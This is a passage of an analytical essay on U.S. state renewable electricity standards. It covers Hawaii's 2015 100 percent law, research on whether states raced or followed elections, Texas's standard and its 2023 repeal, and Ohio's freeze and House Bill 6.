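Hawaii adopted a 100 percent renewable requirement in 2015, three years before California's SB 100, and fourteen more states adopted 100 percent targets between 2019 and 2023. The states may have been competing with each other, or they may have been responding to a shared cause, such as cheaper solar power or one party's election gains.

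### Why Hawaii went first

Hawaii has no neighboring states to buy power from. By 2015 its utilities had long relied on fossil fuels, especially imported petroleum, and its customers paid the highest electricity rates of any state, according to the UNC Environmental Finance Center. Governor David Ige said the state spent roughly $5 billion a year on foreign oil, in a press release that Hawaii Free Press reprinted as *Ige Signs Bill Setting 100% Renewable Energy Goal* (2015).

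An ordinary steam plant generates roughly 580 kilowatt-hours from a barrel of oil, so at $60 a barrel the fuel alone costs about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A wind or solar plant that could deliver power for less would lower bills. Sponsors of higher targets in other states had to explain why customers should pay more for a while, but Chris Lee, the state representative who introduced Hawaii's bill, could argue that the 100 percent goal was necessary to bring costs down, according to *Hawaii First in the Nation to Set 100% Renewable Energy Goal* (Yoshioka, 2015).

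Hawaii's first standard, in 2004, required 20 percent renewable electricity by 2020. By 2015 the law required 25 percent by 2020 and 40 percent by 2030. House Bill 623 raised the 2020 target to 30 percent, kept the 2030 target at 40 percent, and added targets of 70 percent by 2040 and 100 percent by 2045, according to Argus Media's *Hawaii law sets target of 100pc renewables by 2045* (2015). Utilities had to meet a target five percentage points higher within five years, but the rest of the increase was not due for at least 25 years.

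The Senate's version set the final deadline at 2050, and a conference committee of both chambers moved it up to 2045. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 11* (2015) also describes an escape clause for the targets after 2030. A utility can plead circumstances beyond its control if it cannot get enough renewable power on terms that benefit the state's economy compared with fossil fuel. In effect, the last 60 percentage points are binding only while renewable power compares well with fossil fuel on economic grounds.

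On these terms, only two of the 76 legislators voted against the final version of the bill, one in each chamber, according to LegiScan's *HI HB623* (2015). Two House members who had voted no in March supported it in May.

Prestige was evidently part of the law's appeal. The Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Governor Ige signs bill setting 100 percent renewable energy goal* (2015) presents the law as a national first. The head of the state energy office said it would push Hawaii to "stay out in front on innovation", according to NASEO's *Hawaii Governor Ige Signs Energy Bills Making State First of Kind*. Jeff Mikulina of the Blue Planet Foundation, which had campaigned against fossil fuels in the islands, spoke of "a leadership position" in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. But no other state had a 100 percent requirement for Hawaii to match, and the conference report mentions no other state. It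 gives the bill's purposes as less imported fuel and a larger local renewable industry.

### The laws of 2019 to 2023

The timeline in *U.S. State Renewables Portfolio & Clean Electricity Standards* (Barbose, 2024) shows six new laws in 2019, one in 2020, four in 2021, one in 2022 and two in 2023. The table leaves out Connecticut, Nebraska and North Carolina. The laws differ considerably in what they count and whom they bind.

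| State | Year | 100 percent by | What counts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2019 | 2050 | Carbon-free sources | Covers the largest utility, if practicable |
| Maine | 2019 | 2050 | Renewable sources | Goal |
| Nevada | 2019 | 2050 | Carbon-free sources | Goal |
| New Mexico | 2019 | 2045 | Carbon-free sources | Requirement; co-operatives have until 2050 |
| New York | 2019 | 2040 | Zero-emission sources, which the law does not define | Duty on the state regulator |
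| Washington | 2019 | 2045 | Renewable and other non-emitting sources | State policy, after a carbon-neutral requirement from 2030 |
| Virginia | 2020 | 2045 | Renewable sources, measured against sales minus nuclear output | Requirement; the second-largest utility has until 2050 |
| Illinois | 2021 | 2050 | Clean sources, including nuclear | Goal |
| Oregon | 2021 | 2040 | A cut in emissions to zero | Requirement on private suppliers |
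| Michigan | 2023 | 2040 | Renewable and nuclear power, and gas with carbon capture | Requirement |
| Minnesota | 2023 | 2040 | Carbon-free sources | Requirement; the regulator may grant delays |

States where 100 percent is only a goal usually also have a binding renewable standard with a lower, earlier target. Nevada requires 50 percent by 2030, Maine 80 percent by 2030 and Illinois 50 percent by 2040. Michigan and Minnesota raised their renewable standards in the same year they adopted their clean electricity standards, Michigan to 60 percent by 2035 and Minnesota to 55 percent by 2035.

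A renewable standard usually rises each year, so a supplier that falls behind soon has to explain the shortfall. Barbose notes that most clean standards set targets only for the first and last years, with no defined path between them, and that some set a single target for a distant year. Legislators could vote for such a target knowing that no utility would miss it while they were in office.

In 2024, Vermont's legislature overrode the governor's veto and required most utilities to reach 100 percent renewable power by 2030, fifteen years before Hawaii's deadline.

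### The argument that states were racing

*Race to the Top* (Rabe 2006), a report for the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, is the best-known statement of the competition argument and predates all of these laws. Rabe reported that ten states adopted a standard in 2004 and 2005, and that 22 had one by the middle of 2006. The newer targets were also much higher. Iowa's early law amounted to about 2 percent of supply and Wisconsin's 1999 law to 2.2 percent by 2011, whereas New York had set a target of 25 percent by 2013. Rabe's table also listed California at 33 percent by 2020, although that target was still only a proposal. Rabe thought the pattern resembled a multi-state race to the top "in many respects".

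Rabe's explanation is based on investment. Fuel makes up a large part of the cost of fossil power, while wind farms buy no fuel and spend a larger share of their money on labor. A state that imports coal or gas can therefore hope to spend money on local wages instead of sending it to other states for fuel. This appealed to both parties, and Republican governors were in office when 16 of the 22 states first enacted their standards. Some states also wanted to be known as leaders. The director of Massachusetts's Renewable Energy Trust, a public fund, argued that the state should be the leader in renewables because of its universities.

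The same report contains evidence against a race between states. Rabe found "relatively modest interaction" between neighboring states as they developed their standards, and called the laws home-grown. He also observed that renewable developers already established in a state were lobbying it for a higher target, and that in many states they had more influence than environmental groups. This kind of policy feedback can raise targets without competition between states.

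Legislators naming the state they meant to beat would be better evidence of competition. *State Renewable Portfolio Standards*, a 2011–12 law review article by Davies, collects what officials said when they adopted or raised their targets, and they talked mostly about jobs. Oregon's governor promised "hundreds, if not thousands" of them in 2007. Illinois wrote into its statute that it hoped to keep attracting new businesses, and Montana wrote in rural development. These statements are consistent with competition, since an investment that one state attracts may be one that another loses. But none of the statements Davies quotes names a competitor or justifies a percentage by citing another state's. Hawaii's officials came closest when they talked about leading, but no other state was ahead of them.

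### What a race would look like

Davies used a simple game to explain what a race would require. Two states can each keep a rule or tighten it, and a state that tightens alone attracts $75 of industry from the other. The stricter rule brings $5 of environmental benefit and costs $4. Each state does better by tightening whatever the other does, so both tighten, no industry moves, and each ends up $1 better off. If the stricter rule costs $50 instead, each state still does better by tightening, because it takes a net loss of $45 to win or keep $75 of industry. Both tighten, and each ends up $45 worse off.

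A race can therefore produce good or bad rules, but either way competing states should converge on strict ones, because each has to keep up with the others. Davies looked for that convergence in the standards in force by 2011 and did not find it. The number of states with a standard or a voluntary goal had grown from one in 1993 to 37, and the average target was rising. But about a quarter of states had neither, including Idaho, Wyoming and Nebraska, even though most of their neighbors had acted. Seven of the 37 had only voluntary goals. Newer laws did not cover a larger share of each state's customers than older ones, and if anything they gave utilities more time to comply. Davies concluded that some states might be racing but that there was no general race.

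This test would miss rivalry among only five or six ambitious states, or within one grid region. Davies himself thought transmission limits might split the market into regions. For example, a wind developer who wants to sell to California can build in Arizona more easily than in Montana, so Arizona has more reason to compete for that project. The data also end before Hawaii's 2015 law. But Davies does rule out the strong version of the claim, that competition pushed the states as a whole towards ever higher targets.

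An electricity standard is also an odd way for states to compete. Relaxing pollution rules lowers a factory's operating costs. Davies points out that a renewable standard instead leaves the developer's costs unchanged and guarantees a buyer for the power. If that buyer can get the power from a neighboring state, the guarantee helps developers there too. States can also attract plants without a demanding mandate, as Texas and the Midwest did.

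### What predicts a first standard

Most of the statistical work uses event history analysis, which follows each state year by year until it adopts a law. The model estimates the probability *p* that a state without a standard adopts one in a given year:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (share of neighbors with a standard) + *c* × (politics) + *d* × (economy and resources)

If *b* is clearly above zero, adoption by neighbors predicts adoption at home. But neighbors also resemble each other. Suppose liberal states have a 20 percent chance of adopting each year and conservative states a 5 percent chance, regardless of what other states do. Liberal states cluster in New England and on the Pacific coast, so early adopters will tend to have neighbors that also adopt early. A model that leaves out ideology will then show a neighbor effect that does not exist.

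Lyon and Yin (2010), in *Why Do States Adopt Renewable Portfolio Standards?*, tested the jobs argument this way with data from 1994 to 2007. States with higher unemployment were slower to adopt standards, though they should have been the quickest if the aim was to create jobs. According to Davies's summary, a rise of 1.24 points in the unemployment rate cut the odds of adoption by 65 percent, so a state with a 10 percent chance of adopting in a given year would drop to about 4 percent. A Democratic share of the legislature that was larger by a typical amount roughly tripled the odds, which would take the same state from 10 to about 25 percent.

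States with strong wind were also more likely to adopt. Local environmental conditions did not significantly affect when states adopted. Lyon and Yin attribute adoption mainly to political ideology and private interests.

The unemployment result weakens the idea that states competed for jobs, but does not rule it out. A state in recession may want the jobs badly but fear higher electricity prices more. Legislators could also have believed the laws would bring jobs even if their state didn't particularly need them.

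Two other studies compared the influence of neighboring states with that of conditions within the state. Matisoff (2008), in *The adoption of state climate change policies and renewable portfolio standards*, found that internal characteristics, especially political ones, explained which states acted better than regional diffusion did. Matisoff and Edwards (2013), in *Kindred Spirits or Intergovernmental Competition?*, widened the comparison to eight energy policies adopted since 1990. They expected policies aimed at attracting companies, including renewable standards and corporate tax credits, to spread across borders through competition. They expected policies that mainly save energy to spread instead among states with a similar political culture, regardless of location. To identify such states, they used groupings that the political scientist Jack Walker derived in 1969 from the order in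 which states adopted 88 policies between 1870 and 1966.

Matisoff and Edwards found evidence that states follow their political peers, and less support for diffusion across borders. Politics and political culture explained adoption better than anything else. They warned that earlier models of neighbor effects were probably biased because the models omitted traits that nearby states share. Researchers can detect competition when it is strong. For example, Matisoff and Edwards cite work showing that it drove the adoption of state lotteries, where a resident can drive over the border to buy a ticket. Renewable standards do not show the same clear pattern.

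A state that adopts a policy after its peers has not necessarily learned from them, since states with the same political culture may reach the same decision separately. Matisoff and Edwards did not try to distinguish active learning from passive imitation.

The contents of the laws offer a little evidence on whether states competed. Parinandi (2020), in *Policy Inventing and Borrowing among State Legislatures*, broke the state standards into hundreds of provisions and examined which were new and which already existed in another state's law. Government ideology strongly predicted the invention of new provisions, while electoral vulnerability was associated with borrowing existing ones. Politicians at risk of losing office apparently preferred rules that had already survived in another state, which is a form of diffusion through learning.

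### Raising a target that already exists

These results mostly concern a state's first law, not the later laws that raised its targets. A standard event history model drops a state from the sample once it adopts a standard, so it leaves out California's later increases. It also counts Iowa's 105 megawatts and New York's 25 percent alike as adoption. Berry, Laird and Stefes, in *Driving energy*, objected that nearly all the research treated adoption as a yes-or-no choice, and proposed a measure of ambition instead. Carley, Nicholson-Crotty and Miller (2016), in *Adoption, reinvention and amendment of renewable portfolio standards in the American states*, treated amendment as a separate subject. A legislature amending a standard has information that first-time adopters lack, including its own prices and compliance record, and it faces companies that already depend on the law.

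Amendments were very common. The dissertation *Policy innovation and change* counts over 207 legislative changes to standards and voluntary goals between 1995 and 2014. Most made small changes or raised the requirement, and far fewer weakened it significantly. Davies found that 20 of the 37 states had amended their laws by 2011, ten of them more than once. Nearly 80 percent of the amendments raised the target, and almost a tenth lowered it.

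Many of the increases were less demanding than they sounded because they came with later deadlines. Of the 26 amendments that raised a target, 18 also gave utilities more time, by an average of 5.9 years. On average, the laws had required utilities to add 1.47 percentage points of renewable power each year before these increases, and 1.74 afterwards.

Davies reads this as evidence against a race, which seems only partly right. A developer deciding whether to open an office or factory in a state cares about how long demand will last as well as how fast it grows, and a later end date with a higher percentage offers more business in total. The pattern therefore fits a state competing for such companies, which might well choose this kind of amendment, but it fits equally well a state whose utilities had met the old target and whose developers wanted more contracts.

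### Elections and the 100 percent laws

The timing of the later laws is more informative, because many passed soon after Democrats won full control of the state government, meaning the governorship and both legislative chambers. Democrats won full control in Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, New Mexico and New York in November 2018. Five of the six passed their 100 percent laws in 2019, and Illinois followed in 2021. Washington, the other state to act in 2019, had come under full Democratic control after a special election in November 2017. Democrats won Virginia's legislature in November 2019, and its law passed in 2020. They won full control in Michigan and Minnesota in November 2022, and both states passed their laws in 2023.

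Eight of the eleven states in the table passed their laws in the first year after Democrats gained full control. Only Oregon had been under Democratic control for long. Competition between states probably doesn't explain dates that follow elections this closely.

Wisconsin's experience suggests that neighbors' laws don't put much pressure on a state to keep up. It borders Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota, all of which now have 100 percent laws, and it could buy the same turbines and panels at the same prices. Its Democratic governor set a clean-power target by executive order, but the Republican legislature did not enact one, and the state's binding standard has stayed at 10 percent.

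Party control does not fully explain which states adopted targets. In 2021, North Carolina's Republican legislature passed its clean-power law with the support of a Democratic governor, and Nebraska, a Republican state where public bodies supply the electricity, adopted a target. Party control also does not explain the size of the targets. In 2007, Oregon's Democrats chose 25 percent by 2025, and in 2021 they chose zero emissions by 2040. Between 2007 and 2021, wind and solar power became much cheaper, and Hawaii and California showed that a legislature could vote for 100 percent.

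Other states most plausibly contributed through that example. It could have prompted rivalry, but a state that has chosen 100 percent can outdo the others only by setting an earlier date. Hawaii and California had chosen 2045. New York then chose 2040, but Colorado, Maine and Nevada chose 2050 that same year, and Illinois did so two years later. Oregon, Michigan and Minnesota later matched New York's date. Some governors may have wanted an earlier deadline than California's, but the dates did not get steadily earlier, as they would in a race. States copying targets that had already passed elsewhere explains the repeated use of 2040, 2045 and 2050 at least as well.

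Competition therefore explains little about when these states acted, though it may partly explain how ambitious they were. Elections explain most of the timing. The effect of earlier standards is harder to judge because nearly all the states that adopted 100 percent targets already had a renewable standard, as policy feedback would predict, but most were also states where Democrats do well. Virginia is the best case for separating the two explanations, since it had only a voluntary goal before 2020. A new Democratic majority replaced that goal with a binding 100 percent requirement in a single law, so years of experience with a mandatory standard cannot have been essential.

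### Keeping the investment at home

Competition for investment had a clearer effect on the design of the laws. According to Barbose, standards in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic have required more renewable power than those regions added, and imports have met part of the difference. Even if a legislator voted for a standard to create local jobs, the state's customers may be paying for construction elsewhere.

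States responded by favoring local power. Some required plants to be inside the state or to deliver electricity to it. Davies notes that a few barred out-of-state power. Others reserved part of their targets for solar panels, which usually stand on or near the customer's property. New Jersey, for example, required at least 90 megawatts of solar capacity by 2008 and 1,500 by 2020. Rabe described considerable pressure from solar companies for such requirements, because their power cost much more than wind power.

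These rules changed who gained from a higher target. A local installer has only a weak interest in raising the percentage when any plant in the region can supply the certificates, but if they must come from local rooftops, every extra point guarantees work. The installer then has a reason to lobby, as do the unions and landowners who share in the project. A state that tried to draw investment away from its neighbors thus created a group at home that would benefit from the next increase, and that group could keep pressing for a higher target even if the neighboring states did nothing. In California, local preferences mattered enough to the participants to cause the vetoes of 2009.

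Customers pay for local preferences. At the end of 2023, an ordinary certificate in the PJM region cost about $35, while solar certificates in New Jersey, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia cost between $200 and $450, according to Barbose. A 3 percent carve-out at $300 per certificate adds 0.9 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour sold, compared with about 0.1 cents at $35. The states with the highest compliance costs, at 11 to 12 percent of electricity bills, had solar carve-outs and expensive solar certificates. Local preferences therefore strengthen support for a standard, but the higher bills also give its opponents more to object to.

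The support has lasted in at least one state. Since January 2025, Virginia has raised from 1 percent to 5 percent the share of the standard that its largest utility, Dominion, must meet from small installations close to customers.

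## Texas: a target met early and then dropped

Texas raised its renewable target only once, in 2005. It met the new target in 2008, seven years early, and never set a higher one. The legislature repealed the standard in 2023. The industry kept growing throughout. Texas wind and solar farms generated more than 169,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, more than those of any other state, according to ENR's *Texas Legislature Fails to Pass Bills*. This suggests that a large renewable industry is not enough to make a state keep raising its targets.

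### A target in megawatts

The standard began as a small part of Senate Bill (SB) 7, the 1999 law that brought competition to the retail electricity market. Legislators wanted customers to be able to choose renewable power, according to the Texas House Research Organization's 2009 bill analysis, *Expanding the renewable portfolio standard for non-wind resources*.

Most states require a percentage of electricity sales to be renewable, but Texas required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable generating capacity by 2009, on top of the 880 megawatts it already had, according to OpenEI's *Renewable Generation Requirement (Texas)*. The law divided this among competitive retailers by market share, so a company with 10 percent of sales had to retire certificates for a tenth of the required capacity. Because the Texas target didn't rise with sales, as a percentage target does, it became a smaller share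 of the state's power as demand grew.

In 2005 SB 20 raised the requirement to 5,880 megawatts by 2015, about 5 percent of the state's electricity, and added a goal of 10,000 megawatts by 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 91 to 14, according to Public Citizen's *Texas Legislature Boosts State's Renewable Energy Goal* (2005). Two of its sponsors, Republican Senator Troy Fraser and Republican Representative Phil King, later tried to repeal the standard. Republican governor Rick Perry added the bill to a special session on school finance. Supporters pointed out that wind farms in West Texas already paid local schools almost $15 million a year in property taxes.

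Some legislators had wanted a higher target. Earlier that year the House had voted 101 to 37 for 7,880 megawatts by 2017, and another bill proposed getting 20 percent of the state's electricity from renewables by 2020. Fraser promised to consider a further increase if wind power remained cost-effective.

### Power lines to the west

Much of the state's best wind is in West Texas, far from the large cities. Texas had almost 1,400 megawatts of wind power in mid-2005, and Public Citizen said a shortage of power lines was holding back more. Developers would not build wind farms without a line to carry the power, and a utility could hardly justify a line to a place with no power plants.

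SB 20 addressed this by having the state's Public Utility Commission designate windy areas, called competitive renewable energy zones, and plan transmission lines to them in advance. The commission had to order utilities to build the lines needed to meet the renewable goal. A utility ordered to build a line did not have to prove that the public needed it, and the commission had to let the utility charge customers for the cost, however little the utility used the line. These rules appear in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2014* (2023), a later bill to repeal them. By 2009 Texas was investing $5 billion in new transmission, according to the advocacy group Environment Texas.

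Besides creating demand for certificates, the goal gave the commission a legal reason to order power lines that could serve new wind farms long after Texas had met the goal. Electricity customers paid for the lines, so Texas did not build its wind industry through the market alone.

### Why the target did not rise again

Texas had 4,446 megawatts of wind power at the end of 2007, above the 3,272 megawatts of renewable capacity it needed by 2009. In 2008 wind alone passed 6,000 megawatts, more than the requirement for 2015. Renewable energy certificates are worth little when plants produce many more than retailers must buy. A higher target would have helped wind developers only if it had exceeded what they already planned to build, and the power lines mattered more to them.

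The next serious attempt at an increase, SB 541 by Democratic senator Kirk Watson, therefore excluded wind. It would have required 1,500 megawatts from other sources by 2020. Witnesses in favor included the solar developers BrightSource and Tessera Solar and a coalition of energy-storage companies. The Wind Coalition registered its support but did not testify, and its members had little to gain from the bill.

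The Texas Association of Manufacturers testified against the bill. Opponents said manufacturers and schools expected to pay millions of dollars more a year for electricity. To limit costs, the bill let the commission set an alternative compliance payment, capped at $90 at first and $30 by 2020, and suspend the requirement if it burdened customers too much. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 7, with Fraser voting against it, and a House committee approved it 9 to 5, but it did not become law. Legislators also failed to approve $500 million for solar rebates, according to The New York Times' *Solar Push in Texas Fails* (2009). Fraser had sponsored a solar rebate bill that spring, so he apparently objected to the mandate rather than to helping solar power.

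In Texas, the established wind industry no longer needed a higher target, and the newer solar industry was too weak to win a target of its own. In California, wind and solar companies both lobbied for the increase to 33 percent because both could expect contracts from it.

### The repeal

In 2015 Fraser proposed a bill to end the standard and close the program for lines to the wind zones. The Senate voted 21 to 10 for it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Senate Votes to End Renewable Energy Programs* (2015), but the standard survived. In 2023 King, by then a senator, introduced a similar bill, SB 2014. Its sponsors argued that the certificate program was a "jump start" for a new industry and that legislators had never intended a permanent mandate, according to The Hill's *Texas bills call for renewables to help save declining fossil fuel sector*. In testimony for the Sierra Club, an environmental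 group, Reed (2023) opposed the bill but agreed that Texas had easily met the standard and already tripled its 10,000-megawatt goal.

The Senate passed SB 2014 in April 2023, but the bill died in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *TX SB2014* (2023). It was the second separate repeal bill to pass the Senate without becoming law. This time, however, the Texas Legislature also put the repeal into House Bill (HB) 1500, a long bill that renewed the Public Utility Commission's authority to operate. HB 1500 passed by 140 to 1 in the House and 31 to 0 in the Senate. Those votes are weak evidence of support for ending the standard, because a member who wanted to keep it would have had to vote against renewing the commission.

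The law kept a solar-only requirement until September 2025 and preserved the certificate registry for voluntary buyers, such as companies that want to prove they use renewable power. It also ended the commission's duty to order power lines to meet the renewable goal.

In the same session, the industry had to fight Senate amendments to HB 1500 that would have cost wind developers far more than losing a purchase requirement Texas had exceeded for fifteen years. The amendments could have raised electricity costs by as much as $10 billion a year, or 50 percent, according to an estimate from the analysis firm IdeaSmiths reported by the energy news site Canary Media. Negotiators from the two chambers removed many of the most harmful ones.

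### How much did state standards build?

Texas shows that renewable power can grow far beyond a legal requirement, but it doesn't show how much the country would have built without any requirements. Berkeley Lab's annual update offers two rough measures of that. In the first, Barbose estimates that RPS and CES laws required 40 percent of the growth in non-hydropower renewable generation since 2000, or 332 terawatt-hours.

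The second measure sorts new plants by who buys their power and whether their certificates qualify under a state standard. On this measure, 15 of the 43 gigawatts that developers added in 2025, or 34 percent, were related to the standards, well below the share in earlier years. The cumulative share since 2000 is 44 percent. The update also gives this as 167 gigawatts out of 217, which would be 77 percent. The 217 gigawatts appear to be the capacity unrelated to the standards, since 167 is about 44 percent of the two amounts combined.

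Neither measure estimates what the standard caused. A utility may buy wind power because it is cheap and then use the certificates to comply. The plant then counts as related to the standard, even though the utility would have bought the power anyway. Barbose therefore treats the capacity shares as upper limits on how much new capacity suppliers use for compliance. Both measures can also miss real effects. Barbose classes all Texas growth since 2008 as unrelated to the standard, although some of it depended on transmission lines that the commission ordered under the same law.

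Two statistical studies from 2023 tried to isolate the effect of the standards and reached different answers. Deschenes, Malloy and McDonald (2023), in *Causal Effects of Renewable Portfolio Standards on Renewable Investments and Generation*, used data from 1990 to 2019. They took the states that adopted a standard in a given year and compared the later change in their wind capacity with the change in states that had not yet adopted one:

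effect = (change in adopting states) − (change in comparison states)

For example, if wind capacity grew by 1,400 megawatts in the adopting states and by 300 in the comparison states, the estimated effect would be 1,100 megawatts. The comparison also adjusted for differences in wind speed, sunshine, transmission lines, income, electricity prices and the environmental voting records of each state's members of Congress.

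In Deschenes and colleagues' preferred estimate, a standard added an average of 1,220 megawatts of wind capacity, equal to 44 percent of the average capacity in states with standards in 2019. Most of the increase came more than five years after adoption. The estimated effect on solar capacity was 155 megawatts, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the data could not test solar well because large solar farms were rare until about 2010. By what they call a crude calculation, the standards accounted for 29 gigawatts of wind, almost 30 percent of the national total in 2019.

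Older studies often included states that already had standards in the comparison group. Because a standard's effect grows over time, this can subtract the continuing growth of early adopters from the estimated effect on later ones. When Deschenes and colleagues tried the older method on their data, the estimated effect on wind capacity was 13 percent as large as their main result. But the wind estimates from their preferred method are mostly not statistically significant without the full set of adjustments. Their main comparison also records only whether a state has a standard, so Texas counts as having one even in the years when its target no longer required any new plants.

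Feldman and Levinson (2023), in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, measured how many certificates the laws required beyond existing supply, including demand from neighboring states that could buy a state's certificates. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a state with plenty of wind power may adopt a strict standard because it will be easy to meet. They therefore predicted each state's certificate demand from its politics, economy, geography and weather, and tested whether the predicted demand was associated with more renewable generation. This works only if those factors affect renewable power through the standard alone. Party control of a legislature, one of those factors, could also change taxes or the rules on where developers may build.

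Feldman and Levinson found that the standards had small or insignificant effects. In one version of the analysis, standards accounted for at most 11 percent of the country's wind generation since 2000 and none of its solar generation. They are cautious about these numbers because their results varied between versions and some were implausible. They are more confident that the evidence does not support crediting the standards with a significant part of renewable growth.

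Deschenes and colleagues object that this approach does not measure how effects build up over time. The criticism is fair, because power plants take a long time to plan and build. But they acknowledge that a study by Fullerton and Ta, which used the same method as their own, found no effect on wind and solar power combined. The standards probably added a meaningful amount of wind power in some states, but these two studies are consistent with anything from about a tenth to a third of the national total. Both figures are below Barbose's 40 percent, although the periods and measures differ.

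### Does an established industry need a rising target?

After 2008, wind developers in Texas didn't need the state's requirement to keep building, because good wind, new power lines and federal tax credits were enough. If wind farms run at 35 percent of full capacity on average, the old requirement of 5,880 megawatts amounts to about 18,000 gigawatt-hours a year. The legislature would have had to raise it about ninefold just to match what the state's wind and solar farms generated in 2024.

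In 2009 Texas was not among the top ten states for solar generation, and the bill to require more of it had just failed. Texas now builds more solar and battery capacity than any other state, including California, according to Canary Media's *Texas Senate passes bill to upend energy market, spur gas over renewables*. It did this without its own solar requirement, but it had to wait until solar power became cheap. Subsidies and mandates elsewhere, especially in Germany, had helped bring the price down. If every state had waited, the price would probably have fallen more slowly.

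A rising target can also guarantee a minimum share of renewable power, which a profitable industry alone cannot do. Developers in Texas build as much as they can sell, but gas remains the state's largest source of electricity. Without a standard, retailers have no duty to keep buying renewable power if federal tax credits end or gas becomes cheaper.

### Bills against wind and solar power

The political fight continued after the repeal. In 2025 the Texas Senate passed SB 388, which would have required at least half of new generating capacity to come from "dispatchable" sources, which can produce power on demand and are mainly gas plants. The bill included tradable credits modeled on renewable certificates. SB 388 and two other bills against renewable power failed after a broad coalition of industries opposed them, according to Zimmerman's *Three Anti-Renewable Energy Bills Fail in Texas Legislature*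 (2025).

These defeats are some evidence that a large industry can protect itself under a hostile majority. Wind and solar farms pay rent to farmers and ranchers and property tax to rural schools, which gives Republican legislators from those districts a reason to defend the industry. Josiah Neeley of the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports in its *Some Texas GOP lawmakers turning away from wind and solar* (2026) that landowners value the rent as steady income, much like having a few oil wells.

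But renewable companies had help, and blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one. Large electricity users also had reason to oppose rules that could raise prices. In 2009 manufacturers had argued against a solar requirement on the same grounds, so their support depends on renewable power staying cheap.

The industry's growth has also created opponents. Neeley says that now that wind and solar power compete seriously with gas plants, some Texans see them as a threat to oil and gas. When the legislature raised the target in 2005, wind was too small to be a threat. Neeley expects legislators to propose more restrictions in 2027.

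## Ohio and Arizona: how opponents froze and repealed targets

Ohio's legislature froze a target that was still rising, whereas Texas had repealed one that no longer required new construction. The Ohio freeze came six years after almost every member had voted for the target, and the legislature later cut the final percentage by about a third. In Arizona, utility regulators voted in March 2026 to repeal a standard their predecessors had adopted in 2006. Republicans in both Ohio and Arizona helped create the standards and later led the efforts to undo them.

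### Why Ohio's law passed so easily

In May 2008, Ohio's Democratic governor, Ted Strickland, signed Senate Bill (SB) 221, which the Republican-controlled legislature had passed almost unanimously. The law required utilities to get 25 percent of their electricity from renewable or "advanced" sources by 2025, with at least half of that (12.5 percent of the total) from renewables. Advanced sources included new nuclear plants and cleaner coal plants. The renewable requirement started at 0.25 percent at the end of 2009, according to FMLink's *Ohio requires 25% renewable or advanced energy by 2025* (2008). A utility selling 10 million megawatt-hours a year would need 25,000 renewable energy certificates at first, one per megawatt-hour, and eventually 1.25 million.

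Most of the argument over SB 221 was about electricity prices rather than renewable power. Ohio had opened its electricity market to competition, and the temporary plans that held down prices were due to expire at the end of 2008. The bill decided how utilities could set their prices after that, which mattered far more to them than getting a quarter of a percent of their power from renewable sources. It also let a utility stop short of the target if compliance would raise its generation costs by 3 percent or more.

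*Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), by the political scientist Leah Stokes, examines Ohio, Arizona, Texas and Kansas using regulatory records and 108 interviews, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Energy Policy*. Stokes argues that companies and politicians often cannot tell what a law will do when it concerns a new technology or uses an unfamiliar mechanism, which she calls the "fog of enactment". A company may concentrate on the parts of a bill it understands and let through a provision that later takes away some of its business. Stokes said in a Niskanen Center interview, *When and Where Can Climate Policy Succeed?* (2019), that these companies are "learning about the policy during implementation". They attack the policy once they know what it costs them.

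Policy feedback can therefore strengthen a law's opponents as well as its supporters. In the 2015 dissertation *Power politics*, Stokes argues that attempts to weaken a law are more likely to succeed when its opponents are more numerous, more profitable or more influential than its supporters. The law's design helps determine how strong each side becomes. Opponents can lobby officials directly, or work through political parties, public opinion and the courts.

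The 2008 vote fits this account, but the utilities may instead have understood the targets well enough and agreed to them in return for tolerable pricing rules. Either way, legislators voted almost unanimously for a package, so the vote is weak evidence of how many would defend the renewable target on its own.

### The freeze of 2014

Soon after the law passed, the recession cut demand for electricity and shale drilling made natural gas cheap, which lowered the market price of power. FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, owned coal and nuclear plants through a subsidiary that sold their output at market prices. A company that sells 50 million megawatt-hours a year loses $50 million when the price falls by a dollar per megawatt-hour. Wind farms and efficiency programs pushed the price down further, so FirstEnergy had a growing interest in stopping them.

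Republicans won the governorship and the Ohio House in November 2010, which gave them full control of the state government. Bill Seitz, a Republican senator who had voted for SB 221, led an unsuccessful attempt to weaken it in 2013 and compared its targets to Stalin's five-year plans. In 2014 the legislature passed SB 310, and Governor John Kasich signed it. FirstEnergy supported the bill, but the Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed it because the efficiency programs saved its members money.

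SB 310 held the renewable requirement at 2.5 percent for two years and moved the final deadline from 2024 to 2026. It also dropped the rule that half of the renewable power had to come from Ohio. After that, a wind farm in Indiana could supply the certificates just as well, so local developers had less reason to fight for the target.

Another law passed that summer hurt the wind industry more directly. It measured the required distance between a turbine and its neighbors from the edge of the neighbor's land instead of from the nearest house, which left room for very few large turbines on many sites. Ohio had only about 430 megawatts of wind power at the time. By limiting new projects, the legislature also limited the number of landowners, workers and companies who might later defend the standard.

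At first, the freeze only delayed the targets. In 2016 the legislature voted to make them voluntary for two more years, but Kasich, the Republican governor who had signed the freeze, vetoed the bill, and the requirement began to rise again in 2017.

### House Bill 6 and the bribery case

FirstEnergy's subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and the company wanted the state to support its two nuclear plants. House Bill (HB) 6, which Governor Mike DeWine signed in July 2019, gave the plants $150 million a year from a charge on customers' bills. It also made customers cover losses at two old coal plants, one in Indiana, and gave a smaller sum to a few solar farms. The bill lowered the final renewable target from 12.5 to 8.5 percent, ended the requirement after 2026 and closed the efficiency programs.

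The cuts made it easier to win support for the subsidies. A household would pay 85 cents a month for the nuclear plants, but sponsors could promise lower bills overall because customers would stop paying for the efficiency programs and pay less for renewable power. The House passed the final bill by 51 to 38 and the Senate by 19 to 12, with both parties divided.

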